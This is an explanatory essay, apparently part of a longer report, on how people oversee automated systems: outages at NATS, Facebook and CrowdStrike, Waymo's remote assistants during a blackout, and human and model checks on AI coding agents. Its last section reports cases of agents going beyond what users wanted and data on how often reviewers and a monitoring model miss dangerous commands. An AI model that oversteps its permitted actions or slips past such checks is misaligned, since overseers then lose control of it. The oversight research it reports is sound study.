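| 10:12 AM | 1 h 40 min | Level 2 engineer agrees to come to the site |
| 11:47 AM | 3 h 15 min | Level 2 engineer arrives |
| 11:53 AM | 3 h 21 min | Staff contact the Level 3 engineer |
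| 12:39 PM | 4 h 7 min | Manufacturer joins a call |
| 12:58 PM | 4 h 26 min | Manufacturer has the waiting messages moved |
| 1:26 PM | 4 h 54 min | Program processes test plans |
| 2:27 PM | 5 h 55 min | Automatic processing resumes |

The Level 2 engineer had to travel about an hour and a half to the site because only someone at that level could switch the hardware off and on. He led several restart attempts, but none could work while the faulty plan was still in the queue.

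The manufacturer had built both the switch and the program, and its engineers understood how the two interacted. Within about 20 minutes they worked out that one message was arriving repeatedly, and told the operator to move the waiting messages to a separate queue. They did not yet know what was wrong with the plan, but they didn't need to know that to get the program running.

A login problem then held up the restart and accounted for part of a 26-minute delay. The server that started first had no copy of the password database, so it could not verify the Level 2 engineer's correct password.

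NATS calculated that without the engineer's journey, the same steps would have led to a likely solution at 11:23 AM. The same method gives an estimate for calling the manufacturer as soon as the engineer agreed to come in:

| Scenario | Manufacturer joins | Solution found | Automatic processing resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 12:39 PM | 12:58 PM | 2:27 PM |
| No journey | 11:04 AM | 11:23 AM | 12:52 PM |
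| Manufacturer called at 10:12 AM | 10:12 AM | 10:31 AM | 12:00 noon |

The last row is optimistic, because NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes when they called the manufacturer, which helped it find the answer quickly. But even if the manufacturer had needed an extra hour, automatic processing would have resumed almost an hour and a half earlier than it did.

People on the incident calls suggested escalating, but the team kept concentrating on the technical problem. No single person was in charge of the whole incident, and the procedures set no time limit for calling the manufacturer. NATS also had no single list of suppliers' support contracts and contact details. NATS warns that calling suppliers too readily could make them less responsive and leave its own engineers with less experience. A rule to call once the standard steps have failed would avoid most of that risk.

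Engineers also lacked clear documents showing how the systems were connected. NATS described keeping a complete, current map of its systems as "effectively impossible" and classed the problem as minor, but the panel considered it major. The panel has the better argument, because this fault arose between two systems, and the people who knew only one of them could not find it. The shortage of knowledge may also get worse. The panel understood that the staff who know the old flight-data systems would have retired by 2030, the year NATS planned to replace them.

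### Sixty plans an hour

While the engineers worked on the repair, other staff typed in flight data by hand. The program could process about 800 flight plans an hour in a busy period, and the staff could enter about 60. NATS had four hours of flight data stored when the program stopped. In those four hours, staff could enter 240 plans, which the program would have processed in 18 minutes.

The stored data was useful for less than four hours, because aircraft change their routes, speeds and altitudes. Staff gave priority to updating flights already in the air, since controllers need accurate data to keep aircraft apart. NATS estimates that after about two hours there are too many changes for people to enter in time, so storing more data would not postpone restrictions on traffic.

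Two hours and 13 minutes after the failure, Eurocontrol announced restrictions, which allowed 360 flights an hour in UK airspace from 11:00 AM, about three-quarters of expected demand. The limit fell to 60 an hour at 12:30 PM and 30 at 1:00 PM, although NATS exempted 365 flights that it could handle safely. About 5,600 flights operated that day, roughly 2,000 fewer than NATS had forecast.

Manual work succeeded as a safety measure, since the failure caused no reported safety incidents. But manual work could not keep traffic moving normally, and NATS had never intended it to. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

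Typing speed was one of several limits. Swanwick, the control centre in southern England, had seven terminals for entering plans, so 60 plans an hour meant one every seven minutes at each terminal. All the incoming data came through a single printer, in a different format from the one the program normally received, so staff had to convert it by hand. With more typists, the printer might have become the bottleneck. NATS's Scottish centre had terminals too, but its staff had only learned how to make small changes to plans.

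The panel asked NATS what a much larger manual reserve would cost. NATS estimated that supplying 80 per cent of the program's capacity by hand would require about 200 extra staff, working in shifts around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, and would cost £10.75 million a year. NATS also objected that so much manual entry would cause more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. If staff made a mistake in one plan in 100, they would enter more than six faulty plans an hour.

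The panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified a reserve of this size, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements. The failure cost as much as employing the extra staff for seven to nine years, so the reserve might pay for itself if such failures happened every five years and it prevented nearly all the disruption. Together, the other objections are stronger than the price. Besides the risk of errors, NATS would pay for the reserve, while airlines and passengers would get most of the benefit. The reserve would also cover only one of NATS's roughly 270 systems, and its staff might wait years to use a skill that fades without practice.

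### When people cannot reach the machines

Facebook's engineers had more trouble getting to their computers than NATS's engineers did. On 4 October 2021, a command meant to measure spare capacity on Facebook's internal network disconnected all the company's data centres from one another. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that a bug kept an auditing program from blocking the command. Facebook's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they stopped advertising their addresses to the rest of the internet. The servers were still running, but other computers could not find them.

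The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools that engineers normally used to investigate outages, according to Facebook (2021). The company's separate "out-of-band" network for reaching its equipment was down as well. It sent engineers to the data centres, but its own security measures slowed them down by making the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even in person. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a staff member's conference talk (Richard, 2022). AWS's engineers had a milder version of this problem in October 2025, when they had to repair some of their tools during the outage.

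In July 2024 the difficulty was the number of machines. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows and loads early to detect attacks while a computer starts up. On 19 July it sent customers a file of new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one rule made the software try to read a 21st item from a list of only 20, which crashed Windows. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software had never needed to read it.

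More than 8 million Windows systems kept crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. As at NATS, restarting only repeated the fault. If a computer crashes before it can download a correction, someone has to repair it by hand. Suppose a company has 5,000 such computers and ten technicians, and each repair takes 15 minutes. Each technician then has 125 hours of work, more than three working weeks, even if they know the solution on the first day.

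CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that over 97 per cent of its Windows software was back online after five days and about 99 per cent after ten. Those figures cover all computers running the software, including any that never crashed, so the share of affected computers still waiting for repair was probably larger than they suggest.

### What each remedy would have changed

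An independent access route would have helped Facebook most. With a working second network, engineers could have started the repair without travelling or getting through building security. At NATS, restarting the hardware remotely would have saved the engineer's journey, but the restart would still have failed. For CrowdStrike's customers, remote access would have helped only if it worked without Windows, as it does on some servers. Each extra route gives attackers another way in, so a company has to secure it without relying on the systems it is meant to bypass. It can test the route by switching off its main network and login system in a drill and seeing whether engineers can still get in.

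A backup with different software might have prevented the NATS failure. NATS uses such backups for its most safety-critical systems, including radar and radio, but said that developing, integrating and checking different software was expensive. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic organisation that used one for flight plans. Even with different software, two teams working from the same specification can make the same mistake. A hospital that used two security products would have kept some computers running during the CrowdStrike failure, but its staff would have had to maintain both products every day.

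It would probably be cheaper to keep the backup from receiving a message that has just stopped the main system. The manufacturer agreed in hindsight that the design should have ruled this out. But it said the system must not lose any flight plan, because a missing one could corrupt later updates to the same flight. NATS argued that the software could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many. The panel still thought the system should have handled such data better, for instance by quarantining it. The software could set aside the first faulty plan, alert a person to deal with that flight, and shut down only if several more followed. CrowdStrike has since started sending new rules to a small group of computers first, which limits the damage from a faulty file. If one computer in 100 had received the July file before the rest, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million.

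Extra staff for manual work would have helped least at Facebook, because nobody can run a social network by hand. At NATS, a second source of incoming data and fully trained staff in Scotland might have allowed a few more flights, though NATS expected only a marginal benefit from the Scottish terminals. CrowdStrike's customers needed more people for repairs, and a company could have shortened the work by giving ordinary employees clear instructions and the necessary permissions.

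Rehearsals could have exposed several of NATS's problems without anyone foreseeing the faulty flight plan. NATS regularly trained controllers and incident managers for emergencies, but its exercises left out on-call engineers and design experts. If those staff had rehearsed an outage in which every restart failed, they might have discovered that no one was in charge, that the suppliers' contact details were scattered and that one server could not check passwords. The choice of scenario also matters. Facebook's drills for major failures helped its engineers bring services back, but the company had never rehearsed losing the whole network between its data centres.

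The Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) reports that airlines, airports and NATS held their first joint exercise in February 2025 and plan to hold one every year. (NERL is the part of NATS that ran the failed system.) The regulator also counted the recommendations on engineer cover, software testing and different backup software as complete. The backup recommendation only asked NATS to review its policy, so the flight-planning backup may still run the same software as the main system. The report mentions a new command structure and revised job roles for engineer cover, but a specialist may still have to drive in on a public holiday.

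The recommendation to keep as much airspace open as possible during a failure took longer. NATS created the post of Traffic Volume Manager, but the regulator asked for more evidence before accepting the work as complete. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* (2026), all 34 recommendations were either complete or part of continuing policy and practice by June 2026. The regulator's chief executive had already credited NATS's response to an incident on 30 July 2025 with avoiding a repeat of the 2023 disruption. This is encouraging, but one incident is not enough to tell which of the changes helped.

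## Many machines asking a few people for help at once

Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver. When a car's software can't determine with confidence how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote assistant in an office, which may be on another continent. Each request may need only a few seconds of attention, and on an ordinary day a few dozen assistants can support thousands of cars. But if hundreds of cars need help at the same time, the service can break down even though the cars are working. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the assistants could not keep up with the requests.

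### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of machines one person can keep working the fan-out. Suppose a machine runs for a time *T* and then needs a person's help for a time *s*. The whole cycle lasts *T* + *s*, and the person is busy for *s* of it, so by helping machines in turn one person can serve about:

(*T* + *s*) / *s*

A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of ten, meaning that one person can serve about ten such robots. If *c* people share the work and any of them can help any machine, they can serve about *c*(*T* + *s*) / *s* machines, where *T* is how long a machine runs before it needs help and *s* is how long the help takes.

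Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), developed a similar formula for search robots. A driver has to steer a car almost constantly, so nobody can drive two at once, while a factory robot may run for months after a day of setting up. Olsen and Wood divided the time a person spends on each robot into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was trying to do, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two parts probably take longer when there are more robots, so a fan-out calculated from one person helping one robot will be too high. People who didn't trust the robots also stepped in early, so the robots ran for less time than they could have.

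Machines also have to wait, either because the operator is helping another one or because he hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time, *w*, to the formula:

*T* / (*s* + *w*) + 1

Without any waiting, the formula gives the same answer as before. If the robot in the example waits two minutes each time it needs help, its fan-out drops from ten to four. Cummings and Mitchell meant the result as an upper limit, but it is a rough one because when a robot waits while the operator helps another, the formula counts those minutes twice, once as help and once as waiting.

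In an experiment measuring how long machines wait for human help, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Most had experience as pilots or in the armed forces. They completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. On average, drones waited 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem, 82 seconds while the operator worked on it, and 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone. Failure to notice problems accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one.

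Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on which of four versions of the planning software people used. The reduction was 36 per cent even when the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. People using a version that warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four is uncertain.

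An operator also needs some spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. By that rule, the person with ten robots should have only seven. In a simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, where several operators shared many robots, operators also seemed to be more effective when they worked below full capacity.

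### Why average demand is a poor guide

The following example uses invented inputs and does not reconstruct any real event. The numbers of cars and helpers match figures that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has published, but those figures come from different dates.

Suppose 70 helpers serve 829 cars, and each request takes 20 seconds. If a car drives for an hour between requests, the helpers could serve more than 12,000 cars, so they are idle most of the time. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and each car needs help after only 120 seconds of driving. The helpers can now serve only 70 × 140 / 20 = 490 of the 829 cars.

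The other 339 cars have to wait at any given moment. Between them, the helpers finish 3.5 requests a second, so each of the 829 cars gets a turn every 237 seconds. The car spends 120 of those seconds driving and 20 being helped, which leaves a wait of about 97 seconds. Longer handling times make this much worse:

| Driving time between requests | Time per request | Cars that 70 helpers can serve | Average wait | Cars stopped at any moment |
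|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 s | 12,670 | Almost none | 5 |
| 2 minutes | 20 s | 490 | 97 s | 409 |
| 2 minutes | 30 s | 350 | 205 s | 549 |
| 2 minutes | 40 s | 280 | 314 s | 619 |

Doubling the time it takes to handle each request more than triples the wait. Requests may well take longer to handle in an emergency, because a junction with failed traffic lights, pedestrians and stuck cars is harder to understand than an ordinary one.

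A manager who had seen only ordinary days could easily hire too few helpers. On those days about five cars need help at any moment. If they need it for unrelated reasons, their requests are spread out, and more than 12 cars need help at once less than a thousandth of the time. Twelve helpers would therefore seem plenty and 70 excessive, but after the power cut the fleet needs 119 because the cars all meet the same problem together. Backup computers can likewise fail together from a shared cause, which is called common-mode failure.

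The delays would also begin suddenly. In this simplified calculation, the cars could go from one request an hour to one every four minutes without a noticeable wait. Once the driving time between requests falls below 217 seconds, each further second cut from it adds a second to the wait. Managers who watch only the waiting time will therefore see no warning until the helpers have no capacity left.

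In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) worked out how to staff a remote support centre when requests arrive in batches. When a car in the system they studied approaches an uncertain situation, it sends several simulated versions of the situation to different people, who answer before the car gets there. They concluded that such a centre is substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. Each batch in their example comes from one car, but a power cut produces requests from hundreds of cars at once and keeps producing more while the lights are out.

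### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's first account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its service. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

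Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 PM, the company began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and the answers slowed down, leaving some cars standing at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM and hurried to park its cars or bring them back. Waymo doesn't explain in the filing why the trouble began so late. The assistants may have kept up with the growing number of requests until there were too many to handle, as in the example, but the outage may also have spread or the evening traffic may have become heavier.

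Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car cannot proceed without outside help. The figure counts stops, an average of nearly two per car, although SFCTA, the city's transport authority, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a hearing on 2 March 2026. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, including congestion, difficult merges and erratic driving by other people, so the total overstates how often cars waited at dark lights for two minutes or more. It also leaves out shorter waits, which can matter because a car that blocks a busy junction for 90 seconds can hold up a lot of traffic.

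After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most could drive in these conditions, though many waited for permission first.

People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and emergency crews moved two of those cars. Towing was another bottleneck. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which draws on reporting by the Washington Post, describes a flurry of requests to San Francisco's towing companies. One operator said his staff could spend ten minutes to an hour looking for a stuck car because Waymo didn't share the exact location.

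At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports at least one 53-minute wait on hold. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," Sam Cooper of Waymo told the hearing.

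According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests from its cars. Waymo's specialists in dealing with emergency crews are part of its remote assistance staff, so the same people may have had to handle both the hotline calls and the cars' requests. If so, callers who could have told Waymo which car to move first had to wait while staff answered routine questions about traffic lights.

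In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that delays may have depended on the order in which assistants answered requests, as well as on the number of assistants. He had noticed in photographs that some robotaxis were blocking others. If ten cars are lined up at a junction and assistants answer the tenth first, it still can't move, and it may need a new answer by the time the front car has driven off. Smith warned that poor sorting of requests could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He was speculating about Waymo, but the company later told the hearing that it had created a triage system.

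Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune (2025) and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. An earlier suspension would probably have helped, since the assistants would have had more time for the remaining cars as others parked. But cars already on the road still had to reach a parking place or the depot, often through more junctions without working traffic lights. Suspending service would have helped most in the early afternoon, when the lights were already out but the assistants were still answering promptly.

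### What 70 assistants can do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant. Waymo did not say whether it had as many on duty in December.

For comparison, a 2025 study at Coventry University found that one person could supervise five automated vehicles remotely without becoming overwhelmed. The two numbers are for different jobs. Waymo says its assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer questions from the cars, and the cars' software can accept or reject the advice. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the longest delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed help. Waymo's assistants should seldom have this delay because the cars send their own requests.

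This arrangement works only if the cars rarely need help. If an answer takes 20 seconds, the assistants can keep up as long as the average car sends no more than one request every 14 minutes. To keep them below the 70 per cent limit, it should send no more than one every 20 minutes. Outsiders don't know whether Waymo's cars normally do better than that. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey investigated seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles, and none would disclose how often its assistants intervene, so nobody outside a company can calculate whether it has enough assistants.

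Pooling assistants across cities helps when a problem affects only one city. During a blackout in San Francisco, staff who usually answer requests from cars in Phoenix can help. But a faulty software update could affect every city at once, and then there would be no spare staff.

Specialisation also reduces the benefit of pooling. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Only American staff are on the team that handles collisions, police and towing, so the others could not relieve that team in a crisis without more training. Cummings (2020) modelled a dispatch centre for automated vehicles and found that two dispatchers who shared all the tasks coped well with unexpected events. She recommended this over having one of them specialise in automated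 vehicles, although training would probably cost more.

Advice can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The software can reject advice, but that did not prevent the mistake. Nothing suggests the assistant was overloaded, but the case is a reason not to clear a queue of requests simply by telling people to answer faster.

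### Fixes and later incidents

In response to the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information so they request fewer confirmations.

Reducing requests can help more than adding staff. In the invented example, Waymo would need 49 more helpers to eliminate the wait. If marking the blackout halved how often cars needed help, to once every 240 seconds of driving, the original 70 helpers could serve 910 cars, more than the whole fleet. The alert matters because calling in staff and parking cars help only if done early. In December, service was suspended 55 minutes after the surge, so assistants who needed an hour to start work would have arrived too late.

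But the blackout marking helps only with problems its designers expected. It also removes a check from many cars at once, so if someone marks the wrong area, or the cars misjudge dark junctions in some new way, many could make the same mistake. Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its hotline, including a line that stays open during large events. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company also claimed to have strengthened its emergency staffing but gave no numbers.

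The next big disruption in San Francisco came on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after the fireworks, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a report that one disabled Waymo held up a line of others that waited behind it instead of driving round it. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion". Company staff and city crews took several hours to clear the cars, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026).

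The events of 4 July tested Waymo's ability to retrieve cars, which was still poor more than six months after the blackout. They did not test the blackout marking, because dark traffic lights were not the main problem. They may have tested the assistants, but neither Waymo's statement nor these reports include the number of requests or how long cars waited for answers. The date of the fireworks was known in advance, so Waymo could also have planned for the crowd by keeping its cars away from the area or sending them there with full batteries.

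In November 2026 several Waymos stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). The same month, California barred the company from freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The ban concerned how the cars drive, so it is little evidence of whether Waymo has enough assistants.

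A recall that month is more relevant to blackouts. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that it covered how the cars handle junctions where a person directs traffic, as police did at some San Francisco junctions during the blackout. A car that knows the lights are out may still need help to understand an officer's signals, so the blackout marking might not reduce requests as much as Waymo expects.

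### Rules for staffing and disclosure

After the blackout, Cummings called for the federal government to make companies keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). She and Koopman also think companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. Basing the requirement on size makes sense because a confirmation check that causes no trouble in a fleet of 50 cars can block a city's junctions in a fleet of 800, even if the software and the streets are the same.

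After the July gridlock, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transport secretary. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to prove they could handle large crowds and changing traffic before deploying cars at major events. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him asking for more "operational transparency" towards local agencies. Lurie has little authority to impose such rules himself, because the state regulates robotaxis.

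A federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would require a round-the-clock hotline and response plans for emergency crews. According to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026), it would also let officials close areas to driverless cars during an emergency and have the federal road safety agency write national emergency standards. Closing an area would reduce the number of cars needing help there. A hotline would do less, because Waymo already had one in December and nobody answered it in time. For the hotline to work, the bill would have to set a maximum waiting time or require staff who do nothing else during an emergency.

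Waymo supports federal standards for autonomous vehicles and for working with emergency crews. But it told California's regulator in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the state's current rule-making. It also opposed a fixed response time for customer support, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars handle more situations alone.

That argument gives some reason to oppose a fixed ratio of assistants to cars. One assistant for 43 cars may be more than enough when each car needs help once an hour, but it would be far too few in the hypothetical blackout. A fixed ratio could force a company with excellent software to hire people who have nothing to do, and still leave a city short of assistants in an emergency.

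Regulators could instead require companies to report how often cars request help, how long each request takes, and how long cars wait during the busiest hour of each month, because daily averages would hide the surge. Companies could also run drills that send their assistants simulated requests from every car in a city, with staff from the hotline and towing companies taking part. A company that failed a drill would have to add staff, reduce the number of requests or run fewer cars.

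Smith also suggests holding the cars to a minimum standard, set by the industry's definition of a safe fallback. He argues that a car may not deserve its classification as highly automated if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. A car that pulled over to wait for an answer would block far less traffic, and emergency crews could get past it. At a crowded junction, though, a car may need help finding a safe place to pull over.

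## People approving and checking the work of AI agents

A robotaxi sends a request when its software is unsure how to proceed. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, and it can make mistakes without showing any doubt. An agent told to clear out old files, for example, may delete some that a colleague still needs. People who use agents therefore have to decide when to check the work, and they can arrange this in three main ways.

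A person can approve each action before the agent takes it. This can stop an irreversible action, but it may require hundreds of small decisions a day. Each request also shows only one step, so a person may approve 50 harmless-looking steps by an agent that misread the task at the start.

A person can also watch the agent as it works and interrupt it if necessary. He may notice that the agent is heading in the wrong direction, which a single step might not reveal. But watching takes sustained attention, and a command can finish before he has read it.

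A person reviewing finished work can choose when to concentrate on it for a period, and can find errors that show only in the whole result. This review comes too late to stop an agent from emailing the wrong customers. It suits programming better, because software projects usually keep earlier versions of their files, which can be restored.

Few of the actions AI agents take seem to be ones that cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the actions and judged only 0.8 per cent irreversible. If software could reliably pick out those actions, a person could in principle approve them beforehand and review the rest later.

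### Approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, which the company's engineers blamed on "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the share as 97 per cent. Neither figure proves carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were safe. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they do refuse some kinds of request.

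To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A separate AI model that checked the same commands blocked 937 of them (89 per cent), and its rate did not vary with the length of the session.

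The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers protecting their own projects. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have been quick to approve from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. And Anthropic sells the product that the result favours. But even if programmers caught dangerous commands three times as often in their own projects, they would still miss more than half of them.

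The machine check did worse in an earlier test, missing 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. Anthropic said the check was no substitute for careful human review of important infrastructure.

Anthropic made this check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, and the second model judges most other actions. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. The person then has to decide the cases that the two models could not resolve, much like the leftover tasks Bainbridge described.

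### Fewer requests and more careful answers

Human review can still work well if the right requests reach the reviewer. In this invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are harmful, and the company compares two rules for choosing which ones a person sees:

| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent to the reviewer | 30 | 600 |
| Harmful actions among them | 4 | 5 |
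| Share of those the reviewer catches | 80% | 20% |
| Harmful actions caught, on average | 3.2 | 1 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead, on average | 1.8 | 4 |

The broad rule sends the reviewer every harmful action, but in 600 requests, while the narrow rule sends only 30. At 30 seconds each, 600 requests take five hours and 30 take 15 minutes, so the reviewer under the broad rule hurries. The broad rule is safer only if he still catches more than 64 per cent of the harmful actions.

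The narrow rule depends on good selection. If it sent the reviewer only one of the five harmful actions, he would catch 0.8 on average, fewer than under the broad rule. The company also can't easily find the harmful actions that the rule misses. If one were among the other 970 actions and someone checked 50 of those at random, the chance of finding it would be about 5 per cent.

### Interrupting instead of approving

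As programmers gain experience with Claude Code, they give it full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns (the work it does between receiving an instruction and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

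Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users who approve every action can refuse a bad one when asked, so they seldom need to interrupt. Users who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt to correct the same mistake. Experienced users may also have learned which signs of trouble deserve attention. Some of the change may just be users adjusting the default settings, which required approval of every action, to suit their preferences.

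The same figures could also occur if users became less careful. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10 of a new user's 100 turns, and he interrupts five of them. As he gains experience, he sets harder tasks, and the agent makes a serious mistake in 27 of 100 turns, of which he interrupts nine. These error rates are invented, but they show how a person could interrupt nearly twice as often while stopping a third of the serious mistakes instead of half.

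Many interruptions also happen for reasons unrelated to catching mistakes. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32 per cent to people supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. Others came from people who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The comparison may partly reflect who the experienced users were. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

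To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time on tasks of similar difficulty, count the mistakes those people missed as well as the ones they stopped, and record whether each interruption came before the harm. For a stronger test, researchers could randomly assign experienced users either to approve every action or to watch and interrupt, then have independent reviewers look for errors in the results.

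Other data from the company show that people can delegate more without understanding less. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. When sessions ran into trouble, 15 per cent of experts' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 4 per cent of novices'. However, Claude rated people's expertise partly by what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so the definition of an expert already included good supervision.

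Watching also gets harder with more agents, as the fan-out calculation for robots would suggest. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene.

### Reviewing finished work

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), most experiments on human oversight of AI use artificial checking tasks. These experiments are still useful for measuring how well people detect errors, because the experimenters know where the errors are.

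In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed an automatic test, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it passed the test but broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

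Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond running the required test, but often they only reran the example supplied with the task or told the agent to check its own work.

In one task, the agent wrote a program to add up a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds. A participant could run it many times on ordinary charges and get the right answer. To expose the defect, the participant had to enter a charge with an equal refund and check whether the balance came to zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed a defect 35 times, but in five of those cases they did not realise what it meant.

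People took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a defect and 5.8 when they didn't. That doesn't prove that slower review is better, because fixing a defect also takes time. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate good reviews from poor ones, so the kind of camera that detects distracted drivers would be little help here. Skill seemed to matter more, with beginners fixing 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent. That difference is a reason to worry if programmers lose skill by relying on agents.

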